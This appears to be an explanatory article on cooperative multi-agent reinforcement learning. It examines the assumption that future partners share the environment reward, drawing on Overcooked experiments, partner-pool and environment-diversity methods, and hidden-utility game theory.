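# The fixed-reward assumption in cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning: training partners that share the environment reward, and deployed partners that do not

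## How agents are trained to cooperate with partners they have never met

Cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which several agents learn by trial and error to carry out a task together. An agent is any program that observes its surroundings and chooses actions, such as one that controls a video game character, a warehouse robot or a car. After each step, the environment returns a number called the reward, and the learning algorithm adjusts the agent's choices to increase the total reward. In fully cooperative tasks, the designer writes a single reward that every agent receives, called the environment reward.

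Agents that have trained together tend to work well together, but many intended uses require an agent to work with a person, or with another developer's machine, that it has never encountered. Practice with real people is slow and expensive, so developers usually use simulated partners instead and train them on the environment reward too. This approach relies on the fixed-reward assumption, which is that the partners the agent meets later will also be maximising the environment reward. When the assumption is false, the agent may ignore what its partner is trying to do, or get in the way, because it was never trained to respond to a partner with a different goal.

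### A game with one reward

A policy is a rule that gives, for each situation, the probability of each action an agent might take. Yu, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*, describe the two-player case with four ingredients: a set of states, a set of actions, a transition rule that gives the chance of each next state once both players have acted, and a single reward function R. If the players follow policies π and ρ, their expected return is

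J(π, ρ) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ, bₜ) ]

where sₜ is the state at step t, aₜ and bₜ are the two players' actions, and γ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. The E stands for an average over the chance events in the game and in the policies. J takes two policies and returns one number, which is the score of both players. Neither can gain at the other's expense.

In many versions, each player sees only part of the state and must choose its actions based on its own past observations. Researchers call this a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. The players still share a single reward.

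### Self-play and its limits

The simplest way to train for such a game is self-play, in which an agent learns by playing with copies of itself or with a co-trained partner. The algorithm searches for the pair of policies with the highest J, and the developer deploys one member of the pair.

Self-play became known for its success in chess, Go and poker, which are two-player zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss. In these games, sound self-play algorithms converge to an equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither player can do better by changing only their own strategy. *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability* (2023) explains that an equilibrium strategy in such a game secures the value of the game against any opponent. The developer therefore does not need to know who the opponent will be. But convergence depends on the algorithm.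 *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) points out that a single network playing against its latest copy can circle around the equilibrium without ever reaching it, while the average of its strategies over time does converge.

In a competitive game, an agent that plans for the worst scores at least what it expects, because an opponent's mistakes can only help it. A cooperative agent has no such guarantee, since a partner's mistake hurts both players, particularly if the agent did not expect it. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll et al., 2019) illustrates this with two small decision trees. In the competitive tree, the agent takes the branch where it expects 3 points and collects 7 when the human opponent blunders. In the cooperative tree, the agent takes the branch that would yield 8 points if the human played well, but the human blunders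 and the agent collects 1, the worst outcome in the tree.

Cooperation can fail even when neither agent makes a mistake. Cooperative games often have several equally good solutions, called conventions, each of which works only if both players use it. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of robots that must swerve to avoid each other. Each self-play run settles on left or right at random, so robots from different runs crash half the time. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin and colleagues, 2022) argues that self-play alone cannot guarantee good cooperation with people, even with infinite computing power, because people use only a small part of the possible conventions. For example, an agent that invented its own language from scratch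 would almost certainly not arrive at English.

### The lever game

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, illustrate the problem with a simple game. Two strangers face the same ten levers, and each pulls one without communicating. They earn 1 point if they pull the same lever and nothing otherwise. A pair trained by self-play settles on one lever, say the fourth, and scores 1 every time. Another pair might settle on the seventh. If a player from the first pair then plays with one from the second, they score 0 every time. Without labels on the levers, strangers can do no better than choose at random, which earns 0.1 points on average.

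If the payoff of one of the ten levers is lowered to 0.9 and the other nine stay at 1, self-play still settles on one of the nine, because two players who train together can agree on which. Strangers who pick at random among the nine choose the same lever with probability 1/9, for an expected return of about 0.11. If both instead notice that only one lever differs from the rest, they pull that one and earn 0.9.

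Hu and colleagues' other-play algorithm randomly relabels the partner's actions and observations during training, so agents gain no extra reward from agreements based on arbitrary labels. This leads them to choose the 0.9 lever. The designer must specify which relabellings leave the game unchanged. In the experiment, other-play agents from separate runs coordinated on 0.9, while self-play agents, which had earned 1.0 in training, failed to coordinate when paired across runs.

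The players in this game have identical payoffs, know the rules, and can pull a lever, yet they still fail to coordinate. Failure to share a convention therefore doesn't imply that partners' aims conflict, and a method that fixes that failure may not help with partners whose aims do differ.

### From unknown partners to a partner pool

What a developer would like to maximise is the average return with whoever turns up. Let π be the policy of the ego agent, the agent in training for deployment with unknown partners, and let D be the distribution of partner policies it will meet. In the formulation of Yu and colleagues, the deployment objective is to choose π so as to maximise

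E[ J(π, ρ) ], with ρ drawn from D.

Because nobody knows D, training replaces it with a partner pool, a set of frozen simulated partners ρ₁, …, ρₘ, and maximises the average of J(π, ρₖ) over the pool. For example, in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse and colleagues (2021) fill the pool with self-play agents and their earlier checkpoints, a method they call fictitious co-play.

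The best response to a partner is the policy that earns the most reward with that partner. The ego agent has to be a best response to the pool as a whole, without being told which member it is facing. *ConventionPlay* (Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin, 2026) uses a network with memory so that the agent can infer its partner's strategy from the play so far. However, an agent that must first identify its partner may earn less reward than a specialist trained for that partner alone.

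How well these methods work depends on how closely the pool resembles D. The training algorithm determines the pool, while the circumstances of use determine D, so *ZSC-Eval* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) treats the task as generalising beyond the training distribution. The proportions of conventions in the pool also involve a guess. Self-play may find some conventions often and others hardly ever, and people may use them in quite different proportions. Sriraman and colleagues correct for this by drawing every convention equally often, which is still an assumption about future partners.

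### Zero-shot coordination and ad hoc teamwork

Two research traditions address cooperation with unfamiliar partners. The older and broader one is ad hoc teamwork, in which an agent joins teammates without prior agreement. Stone, Kaminka and colleagues (2010) posed it as a challenge to the field in *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams*, using the example of strangers in a park who rush to help an injured cyclist without knowing who has a phone or first aid training. They proposed testing an agent by drawing a competent team from a pool, replacing one random member with the agent, and recording the team's score.

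Zero-shot coordination means cooperating with an unseen partner without further training. In the stricter sense used by Hu and colleagues, the partner has also prepared to meet strangers, whereas an ad hoc teammate may not have. The best policies for the two settings differ in the lever game. Treutlein and colleagues note that the best zero-shot policy always pulls the 0.9 lever. An ad hoc agent whose pool of partners consists of self-play agents should instead choose at random among the levers worth 1, because those partners pull them and the 0.9 lever would earn nothing.

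Zero-shot coordination and ad hoc teamwork also differ in how they treat rewards, which matters more for the fixed-reward assumption. *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues, 2022) defines zero-shot coordination as the special case of ad hoc teamwork in which every agent receives identical rewards. Ad hoc teamwork in general allows teammates to have individual objectives, or even completely different rewards, as long as these do not conflict with the common task. For example, a footballer whose contract pays a bonus for goals may dribble when a pass would be better, and still be playing for the team. However, many authors use "zero-shot" for any meeting with a new partner, including a human.

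### Overcooked

Most of the evidence on these questions comes from one environment, a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked* that Carroll and colleagues built to study them. Two players share a small kitchen laid out on a grid. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and carry it to a serving area. Each delivery earns both players 20 points. A player can move in four directions, stand still or "interact" with whatever is in front of it. A standard test episode lasts 400 steps. Later versions add tomatoes and several kinds of order, with different cooking times and rewards.

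The kitchen's layout determines how much coordination the task requires. In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) trained ten self-play agents on each of the five original layouts and compared their scores in self-play and in cross-play, where agents from separate runs play together. They then repeated the training, starting episodes from a wide range of mid-game situations, including ones that arise when agents from different runs are paired.

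| Layout | Main difficulty | Self-play | Cross-play | Cross-play after varied starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | Avoiding collisions in a tight space | 259 | 257 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | Each player is better placed for different jobs | 278 | 278 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | Moving round a ring without blocking each other | 214 | 96 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | Neither player can make a soup alone | 199 | 138 | 193 |
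| Counter Circuit | Passing onions over a counter beats carrying them round | 163 | 59 | 140 |

In Counter Circuit, changing an agent's partner cuts output from about eight soups to three. Training from varied starting situations recovers most of the loss, even though the agents still train only in self-play. Gessler and colleagues conclude that most failures in the original game come from unfamiliar situations rather than clashing conventions. An agent may therefore score well with new partners in these kitchens simply because it has seen more of the game, which is a reason to treat such results with caution.

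Their own version, OvercookedV2, hides information from the players so that conventions matter more, and until recently every method did poorly on it. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) gave language models a description of the game and had them write policies as code, using tools to write and test programs. On a layout where players must invent a signalling system during the game, self-play agents average 145 points with the partners they trained with and −81 with partners from other runs. Policies written by Claude Fable 5.1 average 174 and 172 respectively. The coding agents scored best with partners from other runs on all six layouts. Chirra and colleagues caution that compatibility between runs of one method is necessary but not sufficient for success with strangers. Their players, like those in the earlier work, all receive the same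 reward.

### Where the fixed-reward assumption enters

A partner in the kitchen can differ from the ego agent in convention, skill or objective. Two cooks differ in convention if, for example, one waits at the counter for onions and the other carries them round. Skill is how well a player pursues a goal. Carroll and colleagues found that their planning agent lost points with a model of human play partly because it expected optimal movement, and people are much slower. A partner with a different objective may be skilled and consistent but play for something other than the score, as when someone who dislikes onions cooks only tomatoes. Such a partner maximises a hidden reward, which only that partner can see.

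It can be hard to tell these cases apart by watching the partner's behaviour. A cook who never touches the onions may expect the other player to fetch them, may not know how the dispenser works, or may not want onion soup. The appropriate response depends on the case. If the partner is following a convention, the ego agent can adopt it or try to steer the partner towards a better one. If the partner lacks skill, the ego agent can do more of the work itself. If the partner has another objective, it is not obvious that the ego agent should pursue the environment reward at all.

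In the deployment objective, D may contain any policy, including those of people who care nothing for R. The training pool is narrower, because each ρₖ comes from a self-play run that maximised J, the sum of R. Separate runs supply a variety of conventions and early checkpoints supply a variety of skill, but the reward is always the same. Yu and colleagues identify this as the point where the method assumes that every future partner will optimise the environment reward. The ego agent practises with early checkpoints that pursue this reward badly and with fully trained partners that pursue it well, sometimes through odd conventions, but never with a competent partner that is working towards something else.

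## The case for training every partner on the environment reward

A developer who writes a reward for a task has decided what counts as success. If the task is to deliver soup, an agent that helps its partner deliver more soup is doing what the developer built it to do. The environment reward is also the only reward the developer knows. Partners might want many other things, but a developer who trains for those has to guess what they are, and the resulting agent may make less soup with every partner.

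People who sign up for these games often have good reason to play for the score. In Strouse and colleagues' human study, participants earned $0.10 for each soup served. Their bonuses averaged $6.74, or about 67 soups over 20 one-minute games, on top of a base payment of $4.00. For a player paid this way, the hidden reward is close to the environment reward.

Many known failures also occur between players who want the same result. *Maximum Entropy Population-Based Training for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (Zhao, Song and colleagues, 2021) describes self-play agents that use one cooking pot and ignore the others. When a human partner fills a different pot, the agent stands waiting for soup from its own. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) found that people follow several conventions when they play Overcooked. The convention that plain self-play discovers was a good guide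 in only half of the situations where conventions mattered. On this view, the developer should train with more conventions and more levels of skill, without changing the reward.

### Fictitious co-play

Fictitious co-play is the simplest method of this kind, and most later work uses it as a baseline. Strouse and colleagues carried it out as follows:

1. Train 32 agents separately in self-play, each starting from a different random network. The runs never meet, so they can settle on different conventions.
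2. Save copies of each agent throughout its training and keep three: the untrained network, the copy that scores closest to half the final score, and the finished agent. This gives 96 partners that differ in skill, with no extra training.
3. Freeze these partners and train the ego agent with them, drawing one at random for each game.

Because the partners no longer learn, the ego agent cannot wait for them to adapt to its habits. It has a memory of the game so far, so it can adjust to the partner it has drawn. All the players learn from the same reward, which is 20 points per soup plus 1 point for each tomato put in a pot, to help beginners get started. (This version of the game uses tomatoes instead of onions.)

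Strouse and colleagues tested which kind of variety mattered by removing the earlier copies from the pool and, separately, varying the design of the partners' networks. The table gives the average number of soups per game across five kitchens.

| Test partner | Full method | Finished partners only | Full method with varied networks | Finished partners only, varied networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
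| Human proxy (a model that imitates recorded human play) | 10.6 | 4.7 | 9.9 | 7.0 |
| Unfamiliar self-play agents | 11.2 | 6.9 | 11.1 | 8.6 |
| Untrained agents | 8.6 | 1.0 | 8.4 | 3.2 |

Including the earlier copies made the largest difference. Training with them produced 8.4 soups with the human proxy from a pool of only 4 self-play runs, compared with 4.7 from 32 runs without them. Increasing the number of runs from 32 to 128 added almost nothing. These results fit the claim that uneven skill is a large part of the problem. However, clumsy partners also lead the ego agent into situations it would otherwise never see, and the experiment does not separate the two effects.

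The 2021 human study had 114 participants. Each played with agents from every training method and stated a preference after every second game. Teams with a fictitious co-play agent delivered more soup than teams with any other agent, including one trained with a model of human play. Participants also preferred the fictitious co-play agent to each alternative, though only narrowly to the agent trained with the human model (p = 0.047). The fictitious co-play agent used the two pots slightly more evenly than participants did, while the other agents strongly favoured one. At the time, the study was important evidence that an agent could learn to work with people without any human data. Newer methods have since outperformed fictitious co-play.

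### Widening the pool without changing the reward

Independent runs differ only by chance, and several may learn nearly the same behaviour. Maximum-entropy population training, the method of Zhao and colleagues, gives the partners a small bonus for behaving differently from one another. Entropy measures how unpredictable a choice is. It is zero when one action is certain and highest when all actions are equally likely. Let π̄ be the average of the partners' policies. Each partner is then trained in self-play to maximise the sum of

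R(s, a) − α log π̄(a | s)

where α sets the size of the bonus. If all five partners turn left at a junction, turning left earns no bonus. If one of the five turns right, that action earns 1.61α. Zhao and colleagues generally set α to 0.01. Even a pool that acted completely at random would then collect only about 7 points in a 400-step game, a third of the value of one soup. The bonus can therefore tip the choice between two ways of making soup, but it gives no partner a reason to want anything else.

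A larger bonus does not give partners other aims either. In Counter Circuit, raising α to 0.04 brought the pool's entropy to 1.791, just below the six-action maximum of 1.792, so the partners' combined behaviour was practically random. At 0.01, entropy rose only from 0.99 to 1.15 in Counter Circuit and fell slightly in Coordination Ring.

The second part of the method changes how often the ego agent plays with each partner. An agent that maximises its average score can do well by concentrating on easy partners, so Zhao and colleagues rank the partners by difficulty and draw the hard ones more often. In their pool of 15 (five agents with three copies each), the formula selects the hardest partner in about 23% of games and the easiest almost never. *Tackling Cooperative Incompatibility for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) goes further, repeatedly measuring which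 strategies work well together and training the next agent to cooperate with those that current agents work with badly. In a study with 130 people, participants preferred the resulting agents to those from earlier methods on several measures.

Zhao and colleagues also prove a guarantee for new partners. Suppose that C is the ego agent's lowest expected return with any pool member, and that a person's probability of taking each action always stays within a proportion ε of some pool member's. Over a game of T steps, the expected return with that person is then greater than

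C(1 − ε)ᵀ

This guarantee is weak for a long game. Over 400 steps, it secures less than 2% of C if the difference is 1%, and 67% if the difference is 0.1%. Its condition is also where the method depends on its partners' reward. If every pool member picks up onions in a kitchen and a person there never does, the condition is not met and the guarantee does not apply.

In practice the method did much better than the bound. Paired with people recruited online, it scored higher on average than fictitious co-play and the other methods tested, and about as high as two people playing together.

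Trajectory diversity compares whole sequences of play instead of single actions. Lupu, Hu and Foerster (2021), in *Trajectory Diversity for Zero-Shot Coordination*, train the ego agent π and the partners ρ₁, …, ρₙ at the same time, to maximise

Σᵢ [ J(π, ρᵢ) + J(ρᵢ, ρᵢ) ] + J(π, π) + α D(ρ₁, …, ρₙ)

Every J is the shared return. D is a version of the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when all the partners produce the same sequences of play and grows as they become easier to tell apart.

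Lupu and colleagues illustrate the effect with a game in which one player picks a row and the other a column of a ten-by-ten grid. Ten squares score the full 1 point. Eight of them share no row or column with another full-scoring square, but the other two are both in the first column, in the first and second rows. A player who always chooses the first column therefore scores 1 with a partner who chooses either of those rows. No other solution lets partners differ without losing points. Agents trained with the diversity term reliably found this solution and coordinated across separate runs, while agents trained without it did only slightly better than chance.

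The gain was smaller in Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a maximum score of 25. A longer paper with the same title, by Lupu, Cui and colleagues (2021), reports that agents from separate runs averaged 24.09 with the diversity term. Without the term, they averaged 23.66 with a pool, no better than the 23.65 they averaged with no pool.

### Varying the kitchen instead of the partner

A more recent argument is that developers have been varying the wrong thing. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, train a single agent in self-play, with no partner pool, but change the environment in every game. Their method, Cross-Environment Cooperation (CEC), maximises

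E[ J(π, π; m) ], with m drawn from M

where M is a large collection of layouts and m is one of them. The layouts differ in where everything starts, but share the same rules and the same reward.

Jha and colleagues suggest that training in new kitchens prepares an agent for new people because it keeps the agent from relying on a memorised routine. In a fixed kitchen, an agent can learn to go to the third cell from the left and press "interact", but this fails as soon as a partner forces the agent off its route. When the kitchen keeps changing, the agent has to learn what onions and pots are for, and general habits such as keeping out of the other player's way.

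Jha and colleagues first tested this in a small grid where two players must stand on different green squares. A self-play agent learns, for instance, to always go up, and fails when paired with a partner it has not trained with that has learned the same. CEC agents from separate runs scored 0.931 on a layout they had not trained on, against 0.955 for a player that always responds perfectly. The researchers then added a pair of pink squares that gave the same reward, so each player also had to work out which colour the other was heading for. This cut the CEC score by more than half, to 0.404. Fictitious co-play scored 0.251, even though it had trained on that layout.

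For Overcooked, Jha and colleagues wrote a program that takes the walls of one of the five original kitchens and places the onions, plates, pots and serving areas at random, while checking that the players can still make soup. The program can produce about 10¹⁷ kitchens. They kept the five originals and 100 generated kitchens out of CEC's training. With partners from other training runs, CEC agents outscored the single-kitchen methods on the five originals, even though those methods had trained on them. On the 100 new kitchens, fictitious co-play scored zero. They summarise the result on their project page as "Environment diversity > Partner diversity".

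The results with people were more mixed. Eighty participants played in Counter Circuit or Coordination Ring. CEC scored significantly higher than fictitious co-play but lower than E3T, a self-play method that makes the training partner act partly at random and trains a second network to predict its actions. Yet participants rated CEC the better partner. They found it the most adaptive and the least frustrating, and it collided with them least often. Jha and colleagues suggest that an agent that adapts to people will lose points whenever their strategy is poor, while E3T may focus too much on the score. The ratings cast some doubt on the view that the score captures what people want, but they concern how the agent behaved and do not show that any participant had a different goal in the game.

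### Varying both

The first attempt to combine the two kinds of variety failed. When Jha and colleagues added E3T's partly random partners to CEC, the average score on the original kitchens dropped from 130.51 to 28.21. They suspected that the combination needed larger networks and longer training.

Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, made it work with a method called Cross-Environment Co-Play (CECP). They first train a set of self-play agents across many generated kitchens. Six of these, each with an early, a middle and a late copy, form the partner pool. The ego agent then trains with a random partner in a random kitchen, to maximise

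E[ J(π, ρ; m) ] − λL

The first term is the shared return, averaged over partners and kitchens. L is a next-state prediction loss:

L = E[ −log p(sₜ₊₁ | zₜ, aₜ) ]

Here zₜ is the agent's internal summary of the game so far, aₜ is its own action, and p is the probability it assigns to the actual next state. The loss is zero when p is 1 and grows as p falls. The partner's action is not an input, so the agent has to predict what the partner will do, and its summary has to hold information about the partner as well as the kitchen. When Zhang and colleagues removed this loss, the agent performed clearly worse with unfamiliar partners.

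Their results qualify the claim that environments matter more than partners. In a simple game where two players must meet at the same goal, CEC coped with new goal locations but did worse with new partners. When both were new, its score was about half of CECP's. Self-play agents had still formed conventions even though the environment changed.

In Overcooked, CECP achieved the highest average score on the five original kitchens, none of which it had trained on, both with partners from other runs and with human proxies. It also beat CEC on 100 further kitchens. Zhang and colleagues recruited 73 people, assigned each to Counter Circuit or Coordination Ring, and had them play one game with each of six agents in random order. The six were CECP, CEC, fictitious co-play, maximum-entropy training and two more methods designed to cope with varied partners. CECP earned a significantly higher average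 return than each of the other five. On five-point scales, participants also rated it more adaptive, less frustrating and less likely to get in their way than the others.

Greater variety among the partners does not explain CECP's advantage. Zhang and colleagues measured how much the members of each pool differed in the actions they chose in the original kitchens. CECP's pool scored 0.30, fictitious co-play's 0.31 and maximum-entropy training's 0.34. The most varied pool, at 0.43, belonged to another method that CECP beat.

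Random kitchens give agents much wider experience of the game, which may explain much of this result. Gessler and colleagues found that self-play agents recovered most of their lost score when trained from varied starting situations, and concluded that Overcooked is not a suitable test of coordination with strangers. They also showed that in OvercookedV2, a harder version of the game, covering the possible situations is not enough for good coordination. Zhang and colleagues leave tests on such harder versions to future work.

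### Kitchens with one dish

The human studies of fictitious co-play, maximum-entropy training, CEC and CECP all used kitchens with one ingredient and one kind of soup. Participants could differ from the agent over pots, routes and who did which job, but they had no other dish to prefer. Good results in these kitchens are strong evidence that an agent can handle unfamiliar conventions and uneven skill, but much weaker evidence that it can handle partners with other aims.

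CECP still came out ahead even though Zhang and colleagues paid every participant $11 regardless of performance, which removed the financial reason to score. But the return counts only soup, so a low score could reflect either a lack of skill or a preference for exploring the kitchen or teasing the agent.

The training has a similar limitation. Zhang and colleagues could read from CECP's internal summary whether its partner was an early, middle or late copy. The agent used this information, putting its onion in the nearest pot when its partner was capable and in the pot that needed just one more onion when its partner was weak, so that at least one soup would get made. They note that the summary captures the partner's broad skill but not its specific intentions. This is to be expected, since partners in the training pool varied in skill but all pursued the same reward.

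Changing the task from game to game does not fill this gap. As Chirra and colleagues describe, OvercookedV2 picks the recipe at random and does not show it to every player, so an agent may have to learn from its partner what to cook. But the partner still scores only by cooking that recipe.

Strouse and colleagues acknowledged in their original paper that fictitious co-play "requires a known and fixed reward function" and may produce poor partners if that reward is a bad match for how people approach the task. Such a mismatch can arise even in a kitchen that just stocks tomatoes as well as onions. Yu and colleagues describe a fictitious co-play agent, trained with partners that made only onion soup, that spoiled the tomato soups its human partner was trying to cook.

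## The case that partners pursue rewards the agent cannot see

Yu and colleagues use the example of the spoiled tomato soups to argue against the fixed-reward assumption. They draw on research in cognitive science, economics and game theory that has found that people's preferences can differ a good deal from an objective they have been given, even a clear one. They conclude that a pool needs partners with other preferences, including ones that lower the score, as well as partners that play for the score.

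### Distant Tomato

Yu and colleagues designed an Overcooked kitchen called Distant Tomato to show the problem. The orders are for a soup of three onions and a soup of three tomatoes, and either soup earns both players 20 points. Tomato soup cooks in 10 time steps and onion soup in 20, but fetching tomatoes takes so much more walking that onion soup is still the faster way to score. A soup that mixes the two ingredients earns nothing, so the players have to agree on what to cook.

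When Yu and colleagues ran fictitious co-play in this kitchen, every partner in the pool settled on onion soup, the best strategy under the environment reward. The ego agent trained with these partners and learned to fetch onions and cook onion soup. But a person may dislike onions and pick up only tomatoes. The agent ignores this and drops onions into the person's tomato soup, which makes the soup worthless and wastes the person's long walks for tomatoes.

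Yu and colleagues tested the agents with a simple program that always tries to put tomatoes in a pot and wanders at random when it can't. It never serves soup, so the ego agent has to. With this partner, fictitious co-play averaged 15.6 points per game, less than one soup is worth. Maximum-entropy training averaged 20.1 and trajectory diversity 23.3, so widening the pool without changing the reward barely helped. Much higher scores were possible, since an agent whose training pool included partners with other rewards averaged 277.9. When the partner was a milder program that spent half its time trying to deliver soup, the onion-trained agents did much better, scoring 165 to 180 points.

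In this kitchen, Yu and colleagues gave the ego agents extra rewards during training, including 10 points for fetching a tomato when a pot held only tomatoes and still had room. They also deducted 15 points for putting a tomato in an empty pot. The agents therefore had a reason to help finish a tomato soup, but not to start one. The onion-trained agents still never learned to help, presumably because their partners so rarely left them a tomato soup to finish.

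The failure lowered scores less when the partners were people. Yu and colleagues assigned 12 volunteers to this kitchen and asked them to score as high as possible. Some still cooked tomatoes. The onion-trained agents averaged about 0.4 wrong placements in pots that already held tomatoes, and never correctly added a tomato to one. Even so, fictitious co-play averaged 351 and 321 points in the two starting positions, slightly more than the 332 and 306 of the agent trained with varied rewards. Ignoring tomatoes lowers the score only a little if most partners cook onions, or adapt once they see what the agent is doing.

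### What the mismatch costs

A small matrix shows how the reward lost depends on the mix of partners. Suppose each player chooses one ingredient and both receive the environment reward shown.

| | Partner cooks onion | Partner cooks tomato |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooks onion** | 10 | 0 |
| **Agent cooks tomato** | 0 | 6 |

An agent trained only with onion partners always cooks onion. With a stubborn tomato partner it earns 0, although it could have earned 6 by cooking tomato as well. If a share p of partners insist on tomato and the rest cook onion, the agent's average is

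10(1 − p)

Now suppose that another agent can see the partner's first move before choosing, and matches it. This agent earns 10 with onion partners and 6 with tomato partners, for an average of

10(1 − p) + 6p = 10 − 4p

If a fraction p of partners insist on tomato, the agent that matches its partner earns 6p more than the agent that always cooks onion. When a fifth of partners insist on tomato, matching earns 9.2 and always cooking onion earns 8. When half do, matching earns 8 and always cooking onion earns 5.

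These losses are all in the environment reward, so they matter even if the agent is not meant to satisfy the partner's taste or give up points for the partner's sake. A developer who wants only soup and regards a preference for tomatoes as a mistake still loses 6 points every time the agent meets a tomato partner and cooks onion. The argument for preparing the agent for such partners therefore does not depend on whose reward the agent ought to maximise.

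The matrix also shows why ordinary training does not produce the better agent. When every training partner cooks onion, p is 0 and both agents earn 10, so training does not favor the one that watches its partner. A network with memory can store the partner's first move, but training never rewards it for using that information.

An agent that waits to see what its partner picks up loses time, which may also lower its score. If it loses c points per game by waiting, waiting is worthwhile only when c is less than 6p, where p is the share of partners that insist on tomato. When p is 5%, the limit is 0.3 points. An agent that has to choose before seeing anything should cook onion unless p is above 62.5%. The usual practice is therefore reasonable when unusual preferences are rare or take a long time to detect.

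A sufficiently varied pool might include partners that cook tomato without any change of reward, because cooking tomato together is a convention. In the matrix, if both players cook tomato, neither can gain by switching alone, even though both would prefer to be cooking onion. But a partner that learns to maximise the environment reward has a reason to abandon this convention, and the bonuses for variety are usually too small to prevent this. Other preferences are not conventions at all, such as a person's enjoyment of covering the counters with plates, which is not part of any plan for making soup.

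### A game with two rewards

To describe such partners, Yu and colleagues define a hidden-utility Markov game. It has the same states, actions and transition rule as the cooperative game, but two reward functions. The ego agent, with policy π, maximises the environment reward R. The partner, with policy ρ, maximises a hidden reward U. Write J(π, ρ | R) for the expected return when R does the scoring, and J(π, ρ | U) for the same play scored by U. A pair of policies (π\*, ρ\*) is an equilibrium if

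J(π\*, ρ\* | R) ≥ J(π, ρ\* | R) for every policy π, and

J(π\*, ρ\* | U) ≥ J(π\*, ρ | U) for every policy ρ.

In words, each player does as well as it can by its own reward, given what the other does. If U equals R, this is the ordinary cooperative game.

In the matrix, suppose U gives the partner 1 point for cooking tomato and 0 for cooking onion, whatever the agent does. The partner then always cooks tomato. The agent's best response is to cook tomato too, which earns it 6 points of environment reward. Cooking onion together is no longer an equilibrium, because the partner would switch to tomato. The agent only has to respond well to the behaviour that U produces, which it can do without seeing U.

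The definition allows any U, including −R, in which case the partner gains whenever the team fails. Wang and colleagues, who use hidden rewards to create test partners, exclude saboteurs by adding the environment reward to every partner's own reward. The rest of that reward is event-based, a weighted sum of counted game events such as picking up a tomato. They also limit the size of the weights and the number of events to avoid very strange behaviour. They acknowledge that such rewards may not fully represent the partners an agent will meet. *CooT* (2025), a more recent method for coordinating with new partners, adopts the hidden-utility game and also builds its hidden rewards from events.

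### A hidden reward for every fixed policy

Yu and colleagues show in a lemma that a hidden reward can describe any partner with a fixed policy, meaning one that depends only on the current state of the game and does not change with experience. For any such policy ρ, there is a hidden reward U for which the game has an equilibrium where the partner plays ρ.

The proof runs as follows:

1. Take the partner's policy ρ and let π be a best response to it under the environment reward. The ego agent's half of the equilibrium condition now holds.
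2. Hold π fixed and treat the ego agent as part of the kitchen. The partner then faces a problem with only one decision-maker, in which each of its actions leads to the next state with a known probability.
3. Work backwards from ρ to a reward that makes ρ the best policy in this problem.

The last step relies on a bonus that Yu and colleagues add to the game to reward unpredictable behaviour. Each player receives α times the entropy of its choice of action. With this bonus, the best policy no longer always chooses the same action, but chooses better actions more often, in proportions that depend on how much better they are. The proportions in ρ therefore show how much more the partner must value one action than another.

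Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, had already proved a closely related result for a single decision-maker. (Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring a reward from behaviour.) In the notation used here, their formula is

U(s, a) = α log ρ(a | s) + v(s) − γ E[ v(s′) ]

where s′ is the next state and v is any function that assigns a number to each state. Whatever v is, ρ is the best policy for the resulting reward.

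Suppose a cook's choice between tomato and onion has no later consequences. If the cook picks tomato 80% of the time and onion 20%, the formula implies that the reward for tomato exceeds the reward for onion by α log(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39α. The choices don't determine α or the absolute strength of the preference, because a cook with a mild preference and a small α makes the same choices as one with a strong preference and a large α.

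Without the entropy bonus, the lemma's suggestion that hidden rewards can account for any partner with a fixed policy is trivial. If U is zero everywhere, every policy earns the partner the same return, so every policy, including ρ, is a best response. The same reward is consistent with a cook who makes only tomato soup, one who makes only onion soup and one who stands in a corner. Cao and colleagues give the constant reward as an extreme case of the problem that many rewards fit the same behaviour. Such a reward is also useless for building a training pool, since a partner trained on it could learn any behaviour.

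The entropy bonus makes the lemma more informative because, once the ego agent's policy is fixed, each reward has exactly one best partner policy, and a constant reward produces only a partner that acts completely at random. However, the proof includes this bonus for both players and the definition of the hidden-utility game does not, so the equilibrium in the proof belongs to a slightly different game.

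The bonus also excludes some policies. Cao and colleagues require every action to have a positive probability, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. A cook who never touches an onion would need an infinite penalty for touching one. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) makes a similar point about players who always take the best action, or who do so except for occasional random moves. Their behaviour shows which action they value most, but not by how much. This matters little for training, because a cook who touches an onion once in a million steps is practically the same partner as one who never does.

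### From hidden rewards to a near-optimal agent

Yu and colleagues use the lemma to prove a theorem about training. Let D be the unknown distribution of people's policies. For any margin ε > 0, there is a distribution F of hidden rewards, and a rule that picks one equilibrium partner for each reward, such that an ego agent that does as well as possible with partners generated from F also comes within ε of the best possible average return with people drawn from D.

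The proof replaces the endless variety of possible policies with a finite list. Yu and colleagues round each action probability to a multiple of 1/K, for some large whole number K. The lemma supplies a hidden reward for every policy on the list, and because v is free, no two policies need to share one. F then gives each reward a probability equal to the share of people whose policy rounds to the matching entry. Playing with a rounded partner instead of the real one changes the return only slightly, and the total loss is at most ε if

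K ≥ 4|A|Rₘₐₓ / (ε(1 − γ)²)
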